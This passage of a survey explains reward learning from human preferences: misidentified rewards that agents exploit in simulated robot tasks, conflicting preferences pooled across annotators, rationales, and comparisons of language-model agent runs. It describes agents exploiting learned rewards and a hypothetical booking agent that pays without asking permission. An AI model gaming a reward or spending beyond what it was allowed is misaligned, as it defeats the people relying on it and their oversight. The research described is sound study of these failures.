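Their main experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers took a skilled agent and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They compared every pair of the resulting 324 trajectories, which ranged from excellent to hopeless, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. The preferred trajectory in each pair was always the one that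 scored higher on the task's true reward function, so the choices contained no mistakes.

They fitted a neural network to these choices and trained new agents on it for a million steps. The table compares those agents with agents trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test choices predicted correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
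| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning had not failed, since on all three tasks the learned reward function gave the bad agent a higher total than the good one. In Reacher, for example, it gave 45.0 points to the agent trained on it and 3.4 to the agent trained on the true reward.

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Suppose the spoon's position is −10 when it is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and +10 when it is 10 cm behind. The true reward rises as the spoon gets closer to 0 from either side, but the learned reward kept rising past 0. Both rewards rise from −10 to 0, and nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so the choices gave little evidence to distinguish them. The spoon's position did influence the choices, so the reward model used a relevant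 feature but learned the wrong relationship between that feature and the reward.

In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. Fast movement had been slightly more common in high-reward situations, so the reward model gave it a small bonus, which can become large if the agent can increase its speed without limit. If each unit of speed earns 0.1 points and no training trajectory exceeds a speed of 5, the error is at most 0.5 points in a test on similar trajectories. An agent that spins at a speed of 100 would collect 10 points. The same reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, as long as the folded arm wasn't spinning.

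More choices helped on only one of these tasks. As the number of pairs grew from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%. In Itch Scratching it never exceeded about 1%. In Reacher it rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward got worse. A fourth task, making a simulated robot called HalfCheetah run, was an exception. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward rated the good agent at least about as highly as the agent trained on that learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. Larger neural networks gave no consistent improvement.

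### Distractors, noise and missing information

A distractor feature accompanies the preferred trajectories but isn't why they are preferred. In Reacher, the distractors included joint angles and speeds, which play no part in the true reward. Removing all the distractors drastically improved the agent's performance, which fell almost linearly as the researchers put them back. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the reward model's error involved a feature that mattered.

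Tien and colleagues then made the simulated person less reliable in four ways. One version followed the Bradley-Terry rule instead of always picking the better trajectory, and another gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third put slightly less weight on earlier events, and the last skipped pairs where both trajectories were poor. The agents became much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs produced worse agents than others with 98.5%. In one comparison, fewer than 3% of the noisy answers were wrong, yet adding more noisy answers seemed to make the agent worse. Test accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between reward models.

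Missing information did the most damage. In a version of Feeding where the reward model's inputs included everything relevant, the agent succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers hid the information about the food, success fell to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward with the same information hidden succeeded 99% of the time, so the policy did not need it, but the reward model did because the choices depended on where the food ended up. Without it, the reward model gave too much weight to the distance from the mouth and some to joint movements that had nothing to do with the task.

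A reward model may receive all the information it needs in a form it can't use. Scratching means touching the right spot without pressing too hard, then touching again a little further along. The reward model received the position and force of the tool but never learned to combine them. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

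### Why maximising the score finds the mistakes

Test accuracy is an average over trajectories like those in the training data, while reinforcement learning leads the agent to trajectories that the reward model overrates. Tien and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance between the learned and true rewards in Feeding. A distance of 0 means that the two are equivalent. In situations from the training data, the reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the one learned from perfect choices (0.165). In situations that agents visited during reinforcement learning, the reward learned from noisy choices was further away (0.164 compared with 0.130).

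To keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, the researchers trained a second network to recognise situations unlike those in the training data and penalised the agent for visiting them. This made the results worse, because the agent could exploit errors in the penalty as well.

The other remedy is to keep collecting comparisons during training, which had helped in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they took 10 trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training. The agent still performed poorly, even though the test error stayed low. The researchers describe this work as preliminary, and preference-based reward repair, which used comparisons against a reference policy, was more successful. But the result shows that new comparisons don't automatically correct a misidentified reward.

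*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related problem in language models, where the reward model learns from the initial model's answers but has to score answers that drift further and further from them. Its remedy is to refit the reward model from time to time, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers resemble the current model's. This significantly improved summaries and chatbot answers. The method requires no new human choices, but it can do little about behaviour unlike anything people have compared.

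The experiments by Tien and colleagues involved no people. The answers were perfect and plentiful, which strengthens the main result because neither careless labelling nor a shortage of data can explain the failures. But the result depends on how the researchers made the trajectories. All of them came from one skilled agent with random actions mixed in, and hardly any put the spoon behind the patient's head. A designer who had thought of that possibility could have included more trajectories that showed it.

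### Pooling the choices of people with different reasons

The choices so far have all come from one person, but most reward models learn from many people's choices at once, which creates a further ambiguity. Suppose the laptop's owner and a colleague in a hurry each compare three routes. The middle route passes over a corner of the laptop and takes long enough to make the colleague late. The table shows how much each route is worth to each person.

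| | Wide route | Middle route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop's owner | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Colleague in a hurry | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If neither makes mistakes, they disagree about every pair. The owner prefers the wide route to the middle one and the middle one to the direct one, and the colleague's order is the reverse. A single reward function fitted to their choices gives all three routes the same score, so it predicts each answer with probability 0.5 even though both people are certain. The robot could therefore take the middle route, which is nearly worthless to both. Their choices would be the same if the middle route were worth 9 to each of them, which would make it an excellent compromise.

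*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem in general. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing, which criterion they are using, or the day of the week. The paper proves that, with unlimited choices between random pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. All three coffee routes win half of their comparisons, so they tie.

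Borda count does not measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises students on paying for college, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it gains users 3.2 points on average but wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

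Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover each option's average value from choices alone. Pooling people's choices still gives the right ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Otherwise, people may have an incentive to misreport what they want, as voters do under Borda count.

One remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that people judged the option in conflicting ways. Researchers tested it on comparisons between chatbot answers in which the hidden context was the reason for each choice. Half of the choices came from people picking the more helpful response, and half from people picking the less harmful one.

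The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the choices scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model trained only on the choices about helpfulness did so 52% of the time, and one trained only on the choices about harm did so 4% of the time but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The better of two distributional models reduced the rate to 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores, and it lost only 2 points of accuracy on helpfulness. When they used its average scores instead, the rate was 32%, which is worse than the ordinary model's. The method detects that people's reasons conflict, but someone still has to decide how to handle the conflict.

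### Noise, lasting disagreement and hidden ties

When people split evenly over a pair of trajectories, they may all be unsure and answering inconsistently. Half may firmly prefer one and half the other. Or nobody may have a preference, and the program forced them to pick. A designer can average out inconsistent answers, but firm disagreement may require separate reward functions, and a lack of preference suggests that the question was a bad one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many choices a designer collects.

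Two changes to the questions are enough to reveal why people's choices differ. One is to let people decline to choose, which directly shows how many have no preference. The other is to ask the same person the same question twice. If two different people disagree 40% of the time but one person contradicts their own earlier answer only 15% of the time, the 25-point gap comes from lasting differences between people, assuming that people don't simply remember what they said before. This comparison also requires many answers to the same question, whereas programs that train robots usually ask about each pair of trajectories once. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data.

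Recording who gave each answer helps too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) simulated three types of chatbot user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. A reward model that used information about the annotators agreed with the users' average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for one that ignored their differences.

But knowing the person's criterion isn't always enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their reward models a label showing whether each person was judging helpfulness or harm. In the original data, people who judged harm had written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and people who judged helpfulness had asked for ordinary assistance. Models trained with each criterion paired only with its own kind of prompt all fell below 55% accuracy when the researchers swapped the prompts. Mixing the prompts during training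 or training the model to ignore the prompt type improved the results. For the coffee robot, the equivalent mistake would be to ask laptop owners only about routes near laptops and everyone else only about routes near empty desks.

### Sorting people into groups

A separate reward model for each person would avoid pooling, but few people will answer enough questions to train one. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which sorts people into a few groups and learns one reward model for each group. PREC is intended for robots such as powered exoskeletons, whose manufacturers must validate every policy before release and can't validate thousands of personalized ones.

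PREC first trains a neural network on everyone's trajectories, without using any of their judgements, to predict how the robot's situation will change from one step to the next. This gives all the reward models a shared description of the robot's movements. PREC then alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their answers and refitting each model to its group's answers. Answers from people outside the group count 5% as much as those from members, which stops a small group's model from fitting a handful of answers too closely.

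Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated users on four walking and running tasks. The users gave different weights to the same three qualities, such as saving energy, staying upright and keeping a regular gait. They labelled single clips as good or bad instead of choosing between pairs, and each user labelled 50 or 100 clips in the main experiments. Policies trained for three or five groups of users generally satisfied users better than one shared policy or 30 individual ones, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. This largely held when the researchers added noise that changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

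PREC's advantage depends on how many labels each user gives. On one task, it did much better than both alternatives when each user gave between 10 and 50 labels. At 500 labels per user, individual reward models gave the highest average satisfaction. The shared policy worked well for the least satisfied users when labels were scarce, but became much worse for them as the number of labels per user rose from 100 to 500.

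The scripted users make the problem easier than it would be with real people. They all cared about the same three qualities, and each combined them in a fixed way. Real users may care about something that only a few of them notice, or change their criteria partway through, as some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed did. PREC also groups people by their answers alone. Someone who worries about damaging the laptop and someone who worries about annoying its owner would give the same answers as long as the laptop works and the owner is in the room, so PREC would put them in the same group.

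## Asking people for their reasons

People who pick the same routes for different reasons would probably explain their choices differently. A program that also collects these explanations, called rationales, could learn from one sentence what a long series of choices might never reveal. Researchers have tried several ways of asking, from having people choose from a short list of features to letting them answer in free text. Freer answers can express more but are harder for a program to use.

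### Naming the feature that mattered most

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) taught a simulated car how people like to be driven. After a person chose between two trajectories, the researchers asked which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was "most responsible for the difference in your preference".

The reward is a weighted sum of these features. The program assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference between the two trajectories:

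P(the person names feature f) = exp(β × w_f × d_f) / (the sum of exp(β × w_i × d_i) over all features i)

Here w_f is the weight on feature f, d_f is how much the trajectories differ in that feature, and β is higher for people who answer more reliably. The wide and direct routes across the desk differ by 0.7 in both clearance and slowness, so a person's choice between them can't separate the two features. The table shows, for β = 1, that asking the person to name a feature can separate them.

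| Weight on clearance | Weight on slowness | Chance of picking the wide route | Chance of naming clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If the program starts with equal probabilities for the three rows, the choice doesn't change them, but the answer "clearance" changes them to 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13.

The extra question also seemed to make people's choices more consistent. In a small pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated that the number multiplying the score difference in the Bradley-Terry rule was 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also named a feature. If two trajectories' scores differ by half a point, people would pick the better one 69% of the time with the first value and 94% with the second. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of pairs, because the program that asked about features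 chose trajectories that differed in only a few features.

People don't always know which feature mattered. In a simulation with one set of true weights, allowing the answer "I don't know" raised the probability the program assigned to roughly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the program used predictions of who would skip the question to choose its pairs, that probability fell to 0.23.

Ten students then answered 20 queries of each kind. In ten new traffic situations, they preferred the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time. This method required two answers per query, but the students said they would accept the extra work to help the car learn. Its main limitation is that people can't name a feature that isn't on the list.

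### Judging feature by feature

A person who names one feature says little about the others. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked about each feature separately. In their main task, people chose between two mushrooms, then said which one's size they preferred, which one's colour, and so on for six features. They fit the reward model to the overall choice and the feature choices together, weighting the two losses equally.

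Peng and colleagues also asked people to describe the features that mattered, and treated any feature a person left out as irrelevant to that choice. Suppose someone prefers the wide route (clearance 0.9, slowness 0.9) to the direct one (0.2 and 0.2) and mentions only clearance. The program swaps the slowness of the two routes and keeps the answer, so a route with clearance 0.9 and slowness 0.2 is recorded as preferred to one with clearance 0.2 and slowness 0.9. This made-up comparison is almost the same as the fast detour against the slow crawl, the pair that separates the two features. If only one of six features matters, one explained choice can produce up to 31 extra comparisons.

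The made-up answers are wrong if people leave out things they care about. Someone who mentions only the laptop may also want the mug to move gently. Peng and colleagues reduced this risk by swapping only the values that the person had seen, rather than assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

With both simulated and real answers, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than were needed with choices alone, especially when few features mattered. The 36 participants were given reward functions to follow, so they didn't have to work out their own reasons. Those who judged every feature took longer and were more frustrated than those who only chose between mushrooms. A third group also wrote descriptions, but didn't differ significantly from those who only chose. The group with the most to do therefore showed less strain than the group with slightly less to do, which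 is odd and may be chance, since each group had only 12 people.

### Marking the steps that mattered

A route can be harmless for three seconds and dangerous for one, whereas a mushroom's colour stays the same. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), people choose between two segments and then mark the important steps in each. On the direct route, they would mark the second the agent spends beside the laptop.

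To use the marks, the program works out how much the reward model's output at each step would change if its input changed slightly. Steps where small changes have a large effect count as important to the model. The program compares them with the steps the person marked and adds the mismatch to the usual loss:

total loss = choice loss + 0.25 × mismatch with the marks + 0.1 × total importance of all steps

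The last term favours models that rely on a few steps, because people's explanations usually mention only a few.

The marks could help a reward model learn that the direct route's low total comes from one bad second rather than four mediocre ones. But they show when something mattered, not what it was. If the mug is both close to the laptop and moving fast during the marked second, the marks don't show which of these the person minded. Karalus preferred asking people to mark steps rather than features because people may not understand a robot's sensor readings and would find it tiring to choose among so many.

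A workshop version, *Tell my why*, describes tests on three simulated robots with 700 comparisons each. On all three, agents trained with marks performed better on average during training, but the difference was clear only for the hopping robot. Agents trained without marks eventually caught up.

No people took part in these tests. A formula made the choices, and another program produced the marks by analysing an already trained agent. Segments could be 50 steps long, so a real person might have to look through 100 steps per comparison. Karalus expects marking to take more effort per query but hopes people will have to answer fewer queries.

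### Saying what to change

People can also skip the choice and tell the robot what to do differently. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended a method that some of them had published the year before. The robot shows a single trajectory, and the person responds with a remark such as "move farther from the stove".

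The program first learns what such remarks mean by training on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first, such as "move faster". A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a language model turns each sentence into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both models until adding the numbers for "move faster" to a trajectory's numbers gives roughly the numbers for a faster trajectory.

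When someone later says "farther from the stove", the program adds the numbers that represent the remark to those that represent the trajectory it showed. The sum represents an improved trajectory, which the robot doesn't have to carry out. The program records that the person prefers the improved trajectory to the original and fits a reward model to that preference with the Bradley-Terry rule. It also takes into account that the person could have asked for something else. Someone who mentions the stove and not the speed would presumably rather have a trajectory farther from the stove than a faster one.

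Ten people used the method to teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon in a toy kitchen while avoiding a pan. They gave 20 remarks and made 20 ordinary comparisons. Remarks took 11.3% less time per query, even counting the time spent typing, because people watched one trajectory instead of two. People also gave higher ratings to the trajectories the robot learned from remarks. However, more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than remarks (six).

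In another study, with ten people, the program used information gain to pick the trajectories it showed. The ratings were slightly higher than with random trajectories, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of the work comes before anyone gives a remark. For the kitchen, the researchers collected 321 trajectories and prepared 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. The robot can't reliably follow remarks about objects that were missing from this training. A remark also specifies what should change but not why. Someone who says "farther from the laptop" could be worried about damage or about the owner.

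### Ticking reasons from a list

Reason tags take less preparation. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared clips of a simulated off-road robot driving to a goal. They ticked one or more reasons for each preference, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". They answered 350 queries in total.

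The neural network that learns from these answers predicts both the reward for each step and which tags the person ticked. Both predictions use the same internal description of the clip, so learning to predict the tags can improve the description that the reward depends on. A smoothing penalty in the loss discourages large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. The robot then trains on the ordinary task reward plus a small multiple of the learned human reward.

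Robots trained on the task reward alone reached the goal without a collision 67.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% when the human reward was added. The human reward also contained the choices and the smoothing penalty, so this difference doesn't show that the tags helped. Nayak and colleagues tested these parts separately, with two multiples of the human reward. Three annotators also compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which method produced them.

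| Human reward learned from | Success, multiple of 0.1 | Success, multiple of 0.2 | Annotators' preference, 0.1 | Annotators' preference, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and tags | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices, tags and smoothing | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Choices alone did no better than the task reward. Adding tags to them raised success by 6.6 points in one setting and 3.3 in the other, and annotators liked the results much more. But the smoothing penalty did at least as well as the tags on every measure in the table, and it requires no input from the person. Adding tags to the penalty raised success by 3.3 points in one setting and lowered it by 8.4 in the other. It also had no clear effect on annotators' preferences, though it made the robot keep slightly farther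 from obstacles.

The tags may have added so little because of the network's design. The network can learn to predict the tag "safe clearance" accurately while its reward output depends on something else, such as the length of the path.

### Making the reason explain the choice

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, published in March 2026, presents ReCouPLe, a method that ties the reward more closely to the reason. It accepts reasons in free text, so nobody has to list them in advance. In its main tests, a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. Size determines the choice, but during training on the picking task the larger cube is always red, which makes colour a distractor feature. Every choice comes with the reason "the cube is larger".

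A language model turns the rationale into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Another network learns to turn each trajectory into an arrow in the same space. Write t for the trajectory's arrow and r for the rationale's. The program splits t into two parts:

part along the rationale = ((t · r) / (r · r)) × r

remainder = t − part along the rationale

A third arrow, made from the task description, converts each part into a reward, and the two rewards add up to the trajectory's total. The program then applies the Bradley-Terry rule only to the reward from the part along the rationale, so that part has to predict the choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two trajectories' rewards from the remainder, so the remainder can't explain the choice.

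Suppose the arrows have only two coordinates. The rationale points along the first, and the task description's arrow is (0.8, 0.6). Early in training, the second coordinate happens to track redness:

| Trajectory | Arrow | Reward along the rationale | Reward from the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the large red cube | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Picks the small blue cube | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
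| Picks the large blue cube | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Picks the small red cube | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The model ranks the training pair in the first two rows correctly, mostly because of colour. After a colour swap, it wrongly scores the small red cube above the large blue one. ReCouPLe penalises the difference of 1.2 in the remainder, which pushes the network to stop responding to redness there. Once the network stops, the large blue cube scores 0.8 and the small red one scores 0.

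Nothing in this explanation so far stops the network from tracking redness along the rationale's arrow. The language model already represents the word "larger", but the trajectory network has to learn what to connect it to. The second training task probably keeps it from settling on redness. In that task the robot places a cube in a bin, and the rationale is the same, but the larger cube is always blue, so size explains the choices in both tasks and redness doesn't. An ordinary reward model could still learn to favour red when picking and blue when placing. Sharing a rationale across the tasks pushes the program towards a single explanation for both.

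The table shows how often each model ranked pairs correctly on the picking task after the colours were swapped.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picking task only, no reasons | 0.54 |
| Picking and placing, no reasons | 0.60 |
| Picking and placing, with reasons but without splitting the arrows | 0.62 |
| ReCouPLe, picking and placing | 0.82 |
| ReCouPLe, with reasons for a quarter of the pairs | 0.78 |

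The 0.82 is best compared with the 0.60, since both models trained on two tasks. The method in the third row adapts Peng and colleagues' approach. It rewards the model for ranking the preferred trajectory higher along the rationale, but also lets the remainder influence the choice. Reasons therefore seem to help much more when training prevents the model from explaining the choice in other ways. When the researchers removed this restriction from ReCouPLe, its average accuracy after the colour swap fell from 0.87 to 0.73.

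Reasons for a quarter of the pairs were nearly as useful as reasons for all of them, which would be slow to write. On the picking task, 200 explained comparisons per task gave better accuracy than 2,000 unexplained ones (0.73 versus 0.69). The wording mattered little. Accuracy rose to 0.87 when the program used 16 different phrasings, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked".

ReCouPLe did worse on some tasks. With four training tasks, its lead on picking shrank to 0.77 against 0.71, and it scored lower on pulling a cube (0.86 against 0.91). In a separate set of tasks with more varied reasons, it was less accurate than the model without reasons at pushing a puck around a wall (0.84 against 0.89), but it did better on a new task for which it had seen no comparisons (0.66 against 0.55).

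All these tests were simulated, and a program generated every reason. In the cube tasks, the reason it gave was always the true cause of the choice. In the other tasks, it picked a reason at random, favouring those that had contributed most to the difference in reward. The results show what a learning program can do with correct reasons, but people may not give correct ones.

### Whether people know their reasons

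*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In its best-known example, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the pair's position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

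Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general ideas about which causes are plausible. These explanations are still likely to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and sounds like a sensible reason.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations more directly by asking them which of two photographed faces was more attractive, secretly swapping the photographs, and then asking for their reasons. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. A follow-up, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), compared the wording of explanations for real and swapped choices and found very few differences. A program is therefore unlikely to distinguish genuine rationales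 from false ones by their wording alone.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one of Nisbett's studies found clear evidence that people did have some access to these processes. In 1984, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as a rich source of data, in a passage quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*. Later experiments found that people forgot or invented a good deal when they reported their thoughts only after finishing a task.

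*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) revisits the stockings study and argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. The argument has some merit. A shopper can know what she noticed about each pair without knowing that its position influenced her, because that influence shows up only when many shoppers' choices are compared.

The coffee query is a fairly favourable case for asking people their reasons, because the laptop is in plain view and protecting it is an obvious reason to take the long way round. People are less likely to notice that their choice was affected by the order of the two clips, or by a smoother style of movement that made a route look safer. Choice blindness is also weaker evidence about choices between robots' trajectories than it might seem, since little depends on which of two strangers' faces someone prefers.

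False reasons do more damage when they are plausible, because people then make the same mistake repeatedly. The formula that Basu and colleagues use allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Suppose someone chooses the wide route because it is slow, but always says "clearance" because that sounds more sensible. If the program starts with the three sets of weights in the first table, all equally likely, three such answers reduce the probability of the correct set from 0.33 to 0.01.

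A stated reason may be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. If a person picks a route because it is on the right side of the screen and then says that robots should keep away from laptops, the stated reason is a better guide for the robot than the true cause, because it describes a standard the person endorses. The designer has to decide whether the robot should learn what drives people's choices or what they say should drive them, and then test it accordingly.

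For the first purpose, the choice between the fast detour and the slow crawl can serve as the test. If someone says they chose the wide route only for its clearance but keeps picking the slow crawl, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. For the second purpose, the designer could point out the conflict and ask which answer the person stands by.

### Reading the reward model

Another approach is to inspect what the program has learned instead of asking people for their reasons. Bewley and colleagues use a reward tree, a model that gives each step a reward by applying a series of yes-or-no rules. For the coffee robot, a very small tree might give a step −2.2 if the mug is within 10 centimetres of the laptop and −0.2 if it isn't. Anyone can read this, whereas the numbers inside a neural network mean little to a person.

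To build the tree, the program first scores each whole trajectory using the Bradley-Terry model. It then adds rules one at a time, each time choosing the rule that most reduces the number of choices the tree gets wrong, and finally removes unneeded rules. Each endpoint of the tree, called a leaf, gets a reward based on the average score of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by how long they spend there.

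Bewley and colleagues tested this on three simulated aircraft tasks, using a formula to answer the queries. Agents trained with the readable trees performed modestly worse than those trained with neural networks. On a scale where 0 is an agent trained on the true reward and 100 is one that acts at random, the typical agent scored between 4 and 12 when trained with a tree and 3 or less when trained with a neural network.

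In one task, an aircraft had to chase another while staying above an altitude of 50. The best tree had 17 leaves and had learned this limit. The researchers traced the low reward for flying below it to 49 comparisons. In all of them, the formula had scored the trajectory that stayed higher as the better one. The researchers could also see two faults in the tree. The ideal distance to the other aircraft was 20, but none of the tree's rules used a distance below 43.3. One leaf also had a high reward because of a single step from a good trajectory, when the two aircraft were far apart.

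The tree also used features that the formula ignored, such as how fast the distance between the aircraft was changing. Bewley and colleagues recognised this as a sign of causal confusion only because they had the formula to compare the tree with. If a person had made the choices, the tree might have used closing speed because the person cared about it, or because certain closing speeds happened to be common in the trajectories they preferred. Averaging the scores makes this confusion hard to avoid, because any situation that is common in preferred trajectories gets a high reward, whether or not anyone likes it.

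A readable model shows what the program learned from a person's choices, but not why the person made them. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) extends readable models to images, using decision trees that can be trained like neural networks and need no hand-written features. It offers evidence that these trees can expose a misaligned reward, but someone has to know what the reward should have been to recognize the problem.

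Readable rules are most useful for deciding what to ask next. If the coffee robot's tree rewards slowness, a designer can see this before the robot learns to crawl across the keyboard. The designer can ask the person whether slowness matters, then check the answer by showing them the fast detour and the slow crawl.

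## Comparing whole runs of language-model agents

The coffee robot's routes last a few seconds, and a person can see most of what matters in them. Many newer agents are language models that act by writing messages and calling tools, such as a flight search or a payment service. For these agents, a trajectory is a run, meaning the full record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The Bradley-Terry rule applies to a pair of runs as it does to a pair of clips, but runs are much harder for a person to compare.

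Reading through an agent's run takes far longer than watching a short clip. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. In *AutoLibra* (2025), a project that turns people's comments on agents into measures of quality, annotators spent up to five minutes going through a single run step by step. At that pace, comparing a pair could take ten minutes. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 labels for each Atari game, and collecting that many could take about 900 hours. Some runs are longer still. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, notes that such runs can last hundreds of steps and that each step has to be judged in light of the earlier ones.

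People also can't check everything. The agent may have relied on a web page they never open or on code they can't follow. And two long runs nearly always differ in many ways.

### A booking made without asking

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for less than €250. In one run, the agent finds a non-refundable ticket for €240, pays with the saved card and finishes in three minutes. In another, it finds the same ticket, asks whether it may buy a non-refundable fare, waits 40 minutes for approval and then pays.

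Someone who compares only the final answers sees the same ticket twice and will probably prefer the one that arrived sooner. Many such choices would teach the agent not to ask before spending money. Reading both runs shows that one agent spent the money without permission. That did no harm this time, but a person who judges by regret would still count it as a bad decision, because the traveller might have said no.

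Even when a person reads the whole run, their choice doesn't show why they preferred it. The agent that asked may also have searched more airlines, checked the baggage rules and written shorter messages. A reward model that gives credit for the number of searches would fit the choice as well as one that gives credit for asking. To separate these explanations, a designer could copy one run and change only whether the agent asks.

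### When people compare the runs

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 had people compare whole runs, and those that did mostly used the choices to evaluate agents, not to train them. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 choices from 779 users over four months. Each user submitted a data-analysis task with their own data, two language models worked on it, and the user chose between the complete results without knowing which model had produced which. The average run took 12 minutes and 28.5 tool calls, and the average report was 13 pages long.

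Users could also tick reasons for their choice. Of the 1,751 choices with reasons, 61% had the tag "More complete", 49% "More accurate" and 32% "Better charts". Reports with more figures and tables tended to win, as did runs that took longer, even after Sun and colleagues controlled for the model used and other measurable differences. A reward model trained on these choices might therefore learn to favour charts, whether or not the charts were what users valued.

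Three language models then judged 500 of the same pairs, and each agreed with the users 66% or 67% of the time. In 37 pairs, all three judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs, and the judges chose it in 25 to 29. This difference is weaker evidence that users neglect correctness than it seems, because the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct.

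In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to read the transcripts of two runs that had both successfully completed the same ride-booking task and pick the more efficient one. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 320 choices, most of them made by one person. The model subtracts 0.24 points for each extra message to the user and 0.12 for each extra tool call, where "extra" means beyond the number that people doing the same task had typically needed.

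If the same penalties applied to the flight, a run that asks one question a human travel agent would not have asked would lose to an otherwise identical run 56% of the time. Han and colleagues warn that such a measure can discourage agents from asking questions that would help the user. Their annotators were told to judge efficiency, so the choices don't show that people dislike being asked for permission.

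On new tasks, the fitted model predicted 91% of choices when the runs differed in the number of messages. When they differed only in tool calls, it did no better than chance, because people preferred the run with more calls exactly half the time. Yet when a second person judged 23 such pairs, the two annotators agreed on 78% of them. They probably shared reasons that a count of calls can't represent, such as whether a call had checked something useful.

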